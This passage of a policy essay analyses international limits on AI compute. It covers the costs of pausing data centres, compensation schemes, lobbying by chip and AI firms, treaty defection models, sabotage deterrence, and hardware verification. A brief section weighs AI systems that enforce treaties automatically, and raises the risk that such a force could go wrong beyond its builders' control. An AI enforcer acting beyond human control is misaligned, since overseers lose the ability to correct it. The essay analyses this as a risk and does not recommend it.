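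These costs assume that data centres are delayed rather than closed. In the Carnegie model, a delayed data centre still earns its revenue, but later, and its owner also pays for the chips later. At the model's discount rate of about 6 percent, pushing $10 billion back by a year reduces its present value by $566 million, so the $543 million mostly reflects this discounting.

Shutting down a data centre that is already running would cost far more than delaying a new one. A site of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a year's shutdown would lose up to $2.4 billion in revenue, more than four times the cost of a year's delay. The savings on electricity would be small, since even doubling its price for the site's lifetime costs only $441 million. The model also assumes chips are replaced every four years, so a year of idleness would waste a quarter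 of their working life. For 10 gigawatts of such sites, a year's delay would cost about $54 billion and a year's shutdown up to $240 billion.

Compensation based on these figures could still pay owners too much, because scarcity raises prices. If a cap halved the supply of compute and rents rose by half, an owner that kept half its chips running would earn 75 percent of its old revenue. If rents doubled, it would lose no revenue and its customers would bear the whole cost. A fair scheme would have to take into account what owners earned under the cap, and the hospitals and small companies renting compute might have a stronger claim to compensation than the owners.

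Lost future revenue and share value come to a much larger sum. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause?* (2026) models a two-year pause from 2028 and estimates that AI companies would lose $604 billion of revenue in the first year and $1.22 trillion in the second. In the model, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls by about 28 percent, or $20 trillion. Bayesian Investor describes the assumptions as fairly arbitrary. A four-year pause lowers the index by only 2 percentage points more than a two-year one, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the slower progress assumed after the pause. No compensation fund could replace $20 trillion, so negotiators would have to limit claims to chips that companies had already bought.

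The cost also depends on how much security the parties want. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running approved work, which would save their owners a lot of money. They acknowledge that a country could then break the agreement quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if members had scrapped their chips and chip factories.

### Who pays whom

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, offers a way to limit claims. Since the early 1990s its richer members have paid into a fund that covers the "agreed incremental costs" of poorer ones. These are the extra costs of switching to safer substitutes, but not every profit that a factory might have made from the old chemicals. A compute fund on this model could pay for chip registries, for inspectors and for moving chips to monitored sites.

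It would not settle how to treat the largest losers, which are rich companies. Few would accept that Malaysia should compensate Google. If the danger comes from the leading developers, paying them to stop looks like paying a polluter to stop polluting. Their defenders would answer that they broke no law and that everyone should contribute because everyone benefits from a safer world. A reasonable compromise would let each government decide what it owes its own companies and have the common fund pay only the costs that the treaty imposes on poorer members.

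In Gan's model, both countries gain from a mutual pause because it lowers risk and development costs. These gains can offset the cost of monitoring, but they also set another limit on what to charge. The agreement works only if neither country pays more for the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the start. If one country gains much more than the other, it would make sense for that country to pay more than half.

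A side payment can be a security concession instead of money. In 1922 Japan accepted a battleship tonnage three-fifths that of the United States or Britain, partly because both countries promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan got a smaller navy than it wanted but had less to fear from the larger ones. It still resented the ratio, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. A Chinese government with a smaller allowance of chips might similarly ask for safeguards on how the United States uses its larger one, such as inspectors in the biggest American data centres.

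### Insurance instead of compensation

Parties that don't yet know which of them will lose can insure one another. Forethought describes a form of mutual insurance in which everybody pays into a pot and whoever suffers a loss draws on it.

The floor in the four-party example is already a policy of this kind, because it gives the same result as grandfathering and then having each party put 40 percent of its allowance into a pool that is split equally. Party A puts in 12 units and gets back 5, for a net premium of 7. If the parties contributed only 20 percent, they would end up with 26.5, 10.5, 8.5 and 4.5 units. The certainty equivalent with equal chances would be about 10.2, which is 60 percent of the way from grandfathering to the floor, and A's premium would fall to 3.5 units. A modest pool thus provides most of the protection, as with Forethought's limited deal between two great powers.

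Real insurance has problems that the example leaves out. A country that lost access because it broke the rules should not collect, so somebody would have to judge why each loss occurred. Countries that expected to lose access would be the most eager to join. The pool would also fail if all its members lost supply at once, and a war over Taiwan would cut off new chips for almost every member. This kind of insurance therefore suits the risk that a single country falls behind or loses its supplier.

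### Sharing what the compute produces

Many countries want the benefits of AI more than the chips themselves, so the parties could leave the compute where it is and share the models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that would not run a new model until its developer had shared it with certain other states, perhaps at a market price. The recipients could use the model privately on their own secure chips, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. This would remove the main weakness of access over the internet, which is that the supplier can cut it off at any moment. The recipients would still need enough chips to run the model, so sharing models works best alongside a floor on each country's compute.

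However, access to models would not give a country much of the income from AI. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI becomes able to do every essential job, hardware such as compute and robots will be the scarce input, and its owners' share of all income will rise towards 100 percent. They expect the share earned by AI software to fall towards zero, though it may surge first. If they are right, a treaty that gave poorer countries free models but no stake in the hardware would give them only the part of the industry whose share of income is shrinking.

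A single country would struggle to tax the hardware, because companies can move it abroad. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal that would base companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country. An international version could charge Google for what it sells in Indonesia, wherever its data centres are, and pay Indonesians a share of the proceeds.

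## Which firms and governments gain or lose from each rule

The third disagreement is over whether those who must adopt a rule have any reason to, however fairly it divides compute. The table gives a rough judgement of how the four approaches would affect the main groups in money and power. It leaves out safety, so anyone who expects uncontrolled AI to cause a catastrophe would add a large gain for everybody under "one limit".

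| Group | Early deal between the powers | One limit for all | Access for restraint | Supplier discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Gain if it reopens China | Lose | Gain | Lose sales, but can lobby for exceptions |
| American cloud companies | Mixed | Lose | Mixed | Gain over foreign competitors |
| Leading developers | Lose some of their lead | Lose | Mixed | Gain over Chinese rivals |
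| Followers | Chinese ones gain | Depends on the cap | Gain | Chinese ones lose |
| Host states | Have little say | Lose new projects | Gain | Lose |
| Chip importers | Have little say | Keep existing models | Gain | Lose |
| Security agencies | Lose freedom to act | Lose | Lose some freedom | Gain |

### Chip designers

Nvidia earns more if it can sell to more countries, and it has opposed most rules that prevent this. In January 2025 it publicly attacked the AI Diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers, as an overreach. Oracle, which rents out compute around the world, did the same. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the framework amid protests from industry and American allies. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies spent on the campaign, because American disclosure forms give a company's total lobbying spending for each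 quarter and the subjects it covered, but not the amount spent on each subject.

That also makes later figures hard to check. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign, led by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to sell more chips to China. CBS's sources said Teter spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, compared CBS's total of $10.5 million with the company's disclosures and found that the two did not fully match.

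If Nvidia sold 500,000 H200s to China at $25,000 each, it would take in $12.5 billion, more than a thousand times the full reported cost of the lobbying.

The US government has a financial reason to allow more chip sales to China because it takes a share of the revenue. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold there, and in December President Trump announced a 25 percent share for Nvidia's H200. On 20 November 2026, a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over his ties to a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still saw no need for further limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

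### Cloud companies and leading developers

Companies that buy chips can gain from rules that hurt Nvidia. Late in 2025 Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported the bill. Congress left it out of that year's defence legislation, but the Commerce Department's January 2026 conditions for H200 sales also put American orders first.

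The big cloud companies also benefited from the November 2026 rule. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects it to divide companies in Singapore into two tiers, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the favoured one. These companies have good reason to prefer the discretion of American officials to a treaty, as long as those officials keep exempting them.

Leading developers also gain from controls that keep chips from their Chinese rivals. Anthropic supported the Diffusion framework in April 2025 and asked the government to tighten parts of it. But discretion has also hurt Anthropic, which had to switch off its two best models in June 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reports that the two developers spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and that Anthropic alone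 spent more than Nvidia. These totals show that developers now have the means to fight a compute rule, but they cover every subject the companies lobbied on and so don't show which rule they would choose.

### Followers

Followers' purchases give some evidence of what they want. Chinese developers have gone to great trouble to use American chips abroad. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters source in the chip supply chain who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had reached Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries in the year before the US government clarified its licence rules in May 2026. An early deal that guaranteed China a minimum of compute would be worth a lot to these companies.

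A European company behind the leaders, such as Mistral, can already buy American chips, so it has less to gain from a guarantee of access to them. A cap on training compute just above the level used for the leading models would suit it better, because the leaders would have to stop scaling up while it caught up. Under MIRI's much lower cap, Mistral would have to stop too.

### Host states and importers

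Malaysia had a lot to lose when the United States imposed its licence requirement in November 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). The United States was the largest foreign investor across the whole economy, with about 60 billion ringgit, but Chinese investors put in about 38 billion. A rule that makes Malaysia choose between American and Chinese investment is therefore expensive for it either way.

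AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to follow the American rules and promised to ask Washington what they required. He welcomed the "clear direction" the rules would give investors. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had operators told not to host or serve them.

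Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not one that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Because he was talking about chips made in Malaysia, and the November rule covers chips shipped there, it is unclear how far he would resist limits on Chinese customers of Malaysian data centres.

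Other hosts also offered cooperation. Ang reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Singapore's ministries said they were discussing with American officials how to arrange "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. This is close to asking for access in return for restraint, though Singapore would have no guarantee of getting it because the decision would be at American discretion.

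Countries that only import chips want much the same thing as hosts but have less to offer in return. Poland and the European Commission objected to the 2025 tiers because they wanted equal access to chips, and neither asked for a worldwide limit. An importer that mainly runs other people's models could accept a cap on training, as long as it could still buy the chips to run them.

### Security agencies and the drafting of the November rule

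Security officials usually want to be able to act quickly on secret information, so supplier discretion suits them best. A single limit would also restrict their own armed forces, and inspections could expose secret work. But in the Megaspeed affair, some of them could not get their own government to act.

Bessent said on 13 November that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months. "Commerce has the pen," he added, in an interview quoted in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026). *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke.

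*Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Its sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed, for fear of escalating the trade war with China, and that Bessent confronted him about it on 5 November. The Commerce Department denied that the confrontation happened. The sources are anonymous, and the two men have been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury, so the details deserve some caution. But Curi and Caputo also checked the official record and found that Commerce had added no companies to its blacklist in more than a year.

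The Commerce Department defended itself in a joint statement with the Justice Department, reported by the Associated Press. It said it had opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month.

Before the scandal, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had already reported that officials were preparing a rule to restrict remote access. The scandal seems to have changed who finished the rule and when. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text that BIS issued on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

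John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule the same day in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Companies had no formal chance to comment before the rule took effect, but they have until 19 January 2027 to ask for changes.

Although Nvidia's allies had lost control of the drafting, the final text protected American cloud companies. Most of the direct costs fell on foreign operators and their Chinese customers, who have little influence in Washington. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in one Malaysian company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 percent the next day.

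### Why named losers organise

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a compute rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 each to 200 million people. The public would gain $20 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion. But $100 is too little for any one person to hire a lobbyist, and each person can hope that someone else will do the work.

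Suppose also that a lobbying campaign costs a company $10 million and makes the rule 5 percentage points less likely to pass. Each of the five companies then expects a campaign to save it $100 million, ten times the campaign's cost.

The Diffusion framework fits this pattern. Nvidia could see which sales it would lose and Poland could see which tier it was in, and both complained. The main benefit, a lower risk that dangerous capabilities would spread, was shared among people who mostly had never heard of the framework. It lasted four months, but a new president took office during that time and might have scrapped his predecessor's rule even without lobbying.

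### Whether hiding the losers helps

If companies fight a rule because they know they will lose money from it, adopting the rule before they can know might help. In the example, suppose everyone knows that the rule will hit five of the 100 companies, but not which five. Each company now has a 5 percent chance of losing $2 billion. A campaign would save it only $5 million on average, less than the $10 million cost, so no company would run one.

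With only 20 possible targets, uncertainty increases lobbying instead. Each has a 25 percent chance of being restricted and expects to save $25 million by lobbying, so all 20 lobby, whereas only five would have done so if the rule had named its targets. In this example, uncertainty reduces lobbying only when there are more than 50 possible targets.

A high cap on training may not avoid a fight with industry, because few companies could plausibly be the first to reach 10²⁸ FLOP. If there were five of them and the cap would cost one of them $2 billion, each would expect to save $20 million from a $10 million campaign against it. A distant start date would do more to discourage lobbying. If the loss were ten years away and managers discounted the future at 15 percent a year, the expected saving would fall to about $5 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so none of them would run one.

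Governments face a similar problem, which the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik described in 1991. Suppose ten countries vote on a compute treaty. Four know that they will each gain 2. Of the other six, two will gain 2 and four will lose 2, but none of them knows which group it will be in. Each of the six expects to lose 0.67 on average, so the treaty fails by six votes to four. Yet six of the ten would have gained from it, and it would have passed if they had all known this.

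If none of the ten knew its position, each would expect to gain 0.4, and all ten would vote for the treaty unless they were very cautious. Uncertainty therefore helps when everybody shares it, as Buchanan and Tullock assumed, but can do harm when only some parties are uncertain. Compute is closer to the harmful case, because the United States knows it controls much of the supply while Malaysia doesn't know how it will be treated. A guaranteed minimum of chips could win over the six doubtful countries by reducing their possible losses.

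The evidence from companies suggests somewhat more fear of being restricted than hope of escaping restriction. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, a property consultant in the Malaysian state of Johor says that investors have become more selective and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find money. One former project manager thought up to half the future data centre capacity that companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Those companies could lose business before any official restricts them, which gives them a reason to oppose vague rules.

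Broad rules can also bring in more opponents. Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators, cloud providers, chip designers, foundries and packaging companies to consider raising concerns about the November rule, directly or through trade associations. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the American watchdog group POGO, found that AI companies' lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026, when they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. The companies spent more before a final law named them, but they were lobbying about much more than compute, so this is only suggestive.

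A government can also act for firms that lose from a rule without being named in it. Many of the companies covered by the affiliates rule of September 2025 had probably never considered hiring a lobbyist, but didn't need one because China raised the rule in trade talks and the United States suspended it.

### Obstacles inside China

The Chinese government could have trouble enforcing a compute treaty it had signed. Local officials win promotion partly by attracting investment, and several provinces are proud of their AI companies or data centres, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou. Olson's problem would apply to provinces as well as companies, because a province that helped a local company hide a cluster would keep the jobs and prestige, while the whole country would bear the penalty if foreign inspectors found it.

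During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They changed their behaviour only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

China's AI regulators, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology, are not independent. They enforce rules in bursts, following the priorities of the state and the Communist Party. If the leadership decided that a national champion needed a training run above the cap, they could hardly refuse. A company could also try to evade the cap without official help, for example by training several models just below it, passing an audit for each, and then merging them into a more capable one.

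In China's civil nuclear industry, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work with two agencies that belong to Party-led ministries, and the arrangement has a good record. This gives some hope that competent regulators who are open to outside checks could be enough, even if they aren't independent. Central inspectors could plausibly watch a few dozen very large data centres, but MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would be much harder to enforce because it would depend on local officials all over the country.

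### Obstacles inside the United States

In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, because two thirds of those voting must approve it. A president who proposed a low cap would have to persuade politicians and business leaders to give up a lead they think they have, and opponents could accuse China of using the treaty to slow America down. Nvidia, the cloud companies and the leading developers disagree about exports, but a low cap would cost all of them money, and they could unite against it.

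If the Senate approved the treaty, the government would still have to carry it out, and the Commerce Department would probably write many of the rules. The Megaspeed affair suggests how one department could weaken them. Curi and Caputo mention a New York Times report that a senior Commerce official abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Commerce's account of its inquiry gives a different impression. Even if Commerce officials acted properly, four other parts of the government wanted a restriction for months and could not impose it.

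Senate bills would reduce the Commerce Department's control over chip exports by letting Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. They would also require the department to track chips after export. The department would find it harder to ignore a restriction that Congress supported, but Congress would also have more power to block chip sales that a president had promised China in a treaty. China would then have less reason to accept limits in return for chips it might never receive.

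## Whether an agreement holds once positions are known

A government that signs a compute agreement while unsure of its position will eventually learn where it stands. If it turns out to be ahead, it may gain more by leaving than by keeping the share it accepted, and no higher authority can force it to comply. The fourth point in dispute is whether an agreement can hold once governments know their positions.

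Ordinary penalties would do little to make a country that has pulled far ahead keep to the agreement. Forethought concedes that sanctions and a bad reputation hardly matter to a country that expects a decisive advantage.

### How much it takes to keep a leader in

In Forethought's example of a race between the United States and China, a leader with logarithmic utility will break an agreement to split evenly once its chance of winning passes about 92.5 percent, unless a penalty would take away enough of what it ends up with.

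| Leader's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement | What breaking it is worth to the leader | Penalty needed, as a share of its final resources |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,981 | None |
| 95% | 6,310 | 21% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 45% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

These figures apply only if the penalty is certain. If it has only an even chance of taking effect, it must take 75 percent of everything at stake from a leader that is sure to win, which is probably more than any trade sanction could take.

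The prospect of future cooperation can deter a government from breaking an agreement, as a penalty would. Suppose each side gains 5 a year under the agreement. A side that breaks it gains 9 in the first year, but the other side then stops cooperating and both gain only 2 a year. If a government values next year's gains at a fraction d of this year's, it should stay if 5/(1 − d) is at least 9 + 2d/(1 − d), which means d must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. For most governments, d is probably higher than that.

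However, this assumes that the other side can still retaliate after a breach. Suppose a breach has a probability w of being decisive, in which case the government that commits it gains 9 every year from then on. A government now stays in the agreement only if d(1 − w) is at least 4/7. If w is 25 percent, d must be at least 0.76, and if w is 40 percent, d must be at least 0.95. If w is above about 43 percent, even a perfectly patient government would leave.

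### Growing in step

Forethought's first remedy is for both powers to grow in proportion, so that neither gets close to a decisive lead. If one adds more chips than the agreement allows, the other responds while the breach is still small. American and Soviet arms control worked roughly this way. The SALT and START agreements limited long-range nuclear weapons, and each side checked the other with satellites and, under START, on-site inspections.

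This arrangement can catch slow cheating. Suppose a power secretly adds chips until its stock is 10 percent above the agreed level after one year and 21 percent above it after two. Inspectors who can count chips only to within 15 percent could miss the first excess but not the second, and a 21 percent lead would seldom be decisive. A secret advance in algorithms is more dangerous because counting chips would not reveal it. If the advance cut the compute needed for a given model to a third, it would be worth as much as tripling the power's chips.

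One answer is to ensure that even a large lead is not decisive. Forethought cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. AI powers could likewise preserve a way for each to disable the other's systems. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

### Expiry dates and reviews

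To limit the risk of signing early, Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This would also help leaders who are unsure how their country's values will change, especially if they don't fully trust the AI systems advising them.

In the surplus model, an expiry date reduces the value of an agreement only slightly, as long as the powers stay fairly close and renew it. Suppose the two powers agree on an even split that expires before the race is over, when the American chance of winning will be either 90 or 10 percent. If they then renegotiate and divide the surplus equally, the side ahead will get 6,989 units and the other 3,011. At the time of signing, that prospect is worth 4,587 guaranteed units to each, compared with 5,000 under a permanent agreement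 and 100 without one. If one side will instead have a 99 percent chance by then, the prospect is worth only 2,052. If they fail to renew, the treaty will have gained them nothing.

A known end date also gives governments a reason to break the treaty before their rivals do. In the last year, a government can take 9 instead of 5 without losing any later cooperation. Its rival can foresee this and so has a reason to break the treaty a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

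Real treaties don't usually break down so completely, but Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty in the 1930s came close to the theory. Japanese designers started work on the battleship Yamato around the time Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty ended in December 1936, and within a year Japan had started building the ship, which was nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit.

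The record of nuclear treaties is more mixed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers for five years, and when the freeze expired both said they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. But the freeze did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added many more while it was in force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

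The Antarctic Treaty has no end date, though its review clause is often mentioned alongside expiry dates. From 1991, 30 years after the treaty came into force, any voting member could call a conference to review it, and none did. Members had spent much of the 1980s negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, which suggests they had the approaching date, or the minerals themselves, in mind. They then dropped those rules and in 1991 agreed to ban mining, with a new review possible from 2048. This was an easy case, because nobody was mining there and members gave up little by agreeing to the ban.

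If a treaty has an expiry date, its terms lapse unless members agree to keep them, so a country that is ahead can gain by stalling. It cannot gain this way if the treaty is only up for review, because the old terms continue unless members agree to change them. A review clause would therefore protect a country that is behind in AI much better than an expiry date would, but a power that expected to lead would be less willing to sign a treaty containing one.

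Members could also extend a ten-year treaty by a year every year, so that its end was never close. If a member refused to extend it, the others would have about nine years' warning. Members could instead tie renegotiation to events. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, asks UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Nobody could race towards a fixed date under such a rule, but the leading developer would be the first to know that it had crossed a threshold and might keep quiet.

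### Automated commitment

Each power could hand the decision to retaliate to an AI system that would carry out the threat even if the power's leaders no longer wanted to. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, a Soviet system for launching missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Unlike Dead Hand, an AI system could answer a small breach with a small penalty. A power could also give an AI system the means to damage that power's own economy if the power broke the agreement. By the figures above, the damage would restrain a leading power that was sure to win only if it reached half of that power's final resources.

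The weak point is that the other power has to know what the system will do, and the system's owner might have secretly built in a way to switch it off. Forethought proposes mutual inspection to address this, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques can't reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier AI system to other parties. A false alarm would also trigger real punishment, which leaders would have given up the power to stop.

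The two governments moved away from this idea, at least for weapons, when they agreed in November 2026 that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement. Automated tariffs or an automatic halt to chip deliveries could still be compatible with that agreement, but a winner would fear these penalties least.

### A joint enforcer and mutual dependence

Forethought also considers an impartial military that the United States and China would build together, controlled by AI systems designed to enforce their agreement. A world police force has never been feasible, because any force strong enough to restrain great powers would be the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks the AI systems might be harder to corrupt than human commanders, since both powers would design them and could check them.

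The countries would have the same difficulty checking this force as they would checking automated retaliation. The force would also have to be able to defeat the countries that built it, so if its AI went wrong, they might be unable to stop it. Anyone who supports compute limits for fear of losing control of AI would probably consider this a worse risk than a broken agreement.

Mutual dependence is a more familiar way to hold an agreement together. Members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, for most of them, their currencies, partly to make conflict less likely. Forethought suggests that rival powers could centralise functions they both perform, and mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib that they develop frontier AI jointly. If each power relied on facilities that the other ran, leaving would hurt both. But Europe took decades to integrate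 this far, and Britain still left, which did it some harm.

The United States and China are reducing their dependence on each other's technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" from China for H200 chips as China tries to build its own. Bessent said the United States doesn't want to separate the two economies, only to "de-risk". De-risking would reduce the harm from a future breach of a treaty.

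### The threat to disable a rival's AI

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive lead would sabotage the rival's AI project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Since each knows the other could do this, neither should try to gain such a lead. Forethought cites the idea as one way to keep both powers vulnerable.

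The threat of sabotage can deter a leader even if the sabotage might fail. Suppose a leader is sure to win unless its rival sabotages it, and successful sabotage would return the race to even odds. With logarithmic utility, a 15 percent chance of success is enough to make the leader keep to an even split. With square-root utility, which assumes less risk aversion, the chance would have to be 59 percent.

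A rival's threat to attack data centres might not stop a decisive training run. The rival would have to notice the run in time, and the developer could spread training over many sites, move it underground, or copy the finished model to places the rival didn't know about. Iran showed in March 2026 that it could hit data centres in the Gulf, but bombing one in Texas or Inner Mongolia would risk nuclear war, so the threat might not be believable. The threat is most dangerous if intelligence is poor, because a government could mistake an ordinary training run for a bid to dominate the world.

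The parties could make the threat of sabotage safer by agreeing on which activities would justify it, putting large data centres far from cities, and requiring time for explanations before anyone acted. MAIM would still do little for countries such as Malaysia or Kenya, which couldn't credibly threaten either power.

Forethought expects a real agreement to combine several of these mechanisms. It is unsure whether they would work but is more hopeful than not, and it worries that officials might find the best ones too strange to trust. Nearly all of the mechanisms require each side to see what the other is doing.

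### What inspectors can establish

Governments could verify quite a lot about AI hardware with methods that exist now or soon will. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says they could check how much compute a party has, where it is, and how much of it is used to train models rather than run them. Inspectors could also check where training data came from and whether a developer had carried out promised safety tests.

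Some of this would not require new chips. Inspectors could fit existing data centres with power meters that detect tampering, and with monitors that measure how much data passes between chips. These would show patterns of energy use and communication over time but not what a computation was for, so they would miss a laboratory that used its permitted chips to look for better algorithms.

Speed matters as well as detail. A large company could pass MIRI's proposed cap within hours, so an inspector who read the meters once a day would learn of the breach only after it happened. A follower that secretly resumed work during a longer pause would need more time to catch up, between four and five months in Gan's example with equal compute. Inspectors would have to detect the cheating, and governments would have to agree on a response, within that time.

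*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) assesses how far governments could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
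| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

Harack and colleagues base their judgement about data centres on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also suppose that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty might have to cover. One workable scheme would put special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres. The parties would also set up a separate data centre, checked by all of them, for running tests without exposing one another's secrets.

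Harack and colleagues compare this with the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles made possible treaties such as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Their five-year estimate depends on serious investment, so waiting for a treaty before investing would delay any strict limit on training by years. No two rival powers are publicly known to have tried such a scheme on each other's data centres. Even a successful scheme would not help with the last row of the table, because governments are very unlikely to open their weapons to detailed inspection.

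Countries may refuse inspection even if it works, because the information that proves compliance can also help an enemy. For example, an enemy could use the location of a data centre, which is useful to inspectors, to bomb it. Recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that it is probably not secure against every attack a state could attempt.

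### Chips that accept later rules

Governments could install the means of enforcing limits on AI compute before they agree on the limits or know whom they will bind. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are built-in checking devices, could follow a set of rules that authorised parties would later replace. Those parties could then lower a cap as algorithms improved without changing the hardware.

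That would make control of the updates the most important term of the agreement.

| Who can change the rules | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's maker | Updates are quick | Its home government could order it to restrict one country |
| The United States and China, with a veto each | Neither can turn the chips against the other | They could jointly restrict everyone else |
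| A majority of a larger council | Smaller countries have a say | The two powers might not accept being outvoted |
| Nobody, once the chips are installed | Buyers know what they are getting | The rules go out of date |

If two powers each have a veto, the default when they disagree can also favour one of them. If the old rules stay in force, whichever power they favour can block any change. If the chips stop working without fresh approval, as in Buterin's signature scheme, the power with more unlocked chips can hold out longer. Limits on the updates would reduce the stakes. For example, the hardware could accept only rules that applied to every device alike and lowered a training cap by no more than a factor of three in a year.

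Spies and saboteurs could also use an update channel to get in. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. A device openly designed to accept commands from outside would attract much more suspicion. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks several countries would have to audit the hardware and software to be confident that there were no backdoors. It also expects that sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to reach enough of the world's compute.

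### What governments have accepted so far

The commitments governments made in late 2026 don't limit anyone's compute. They show which promises governments find easy to make, but not whether a leader would keep to a compute limit.

The United States and China have made two agreements on AI. In September, the two presidents agreed to open a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent, who described the November agreement to CNBC, said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

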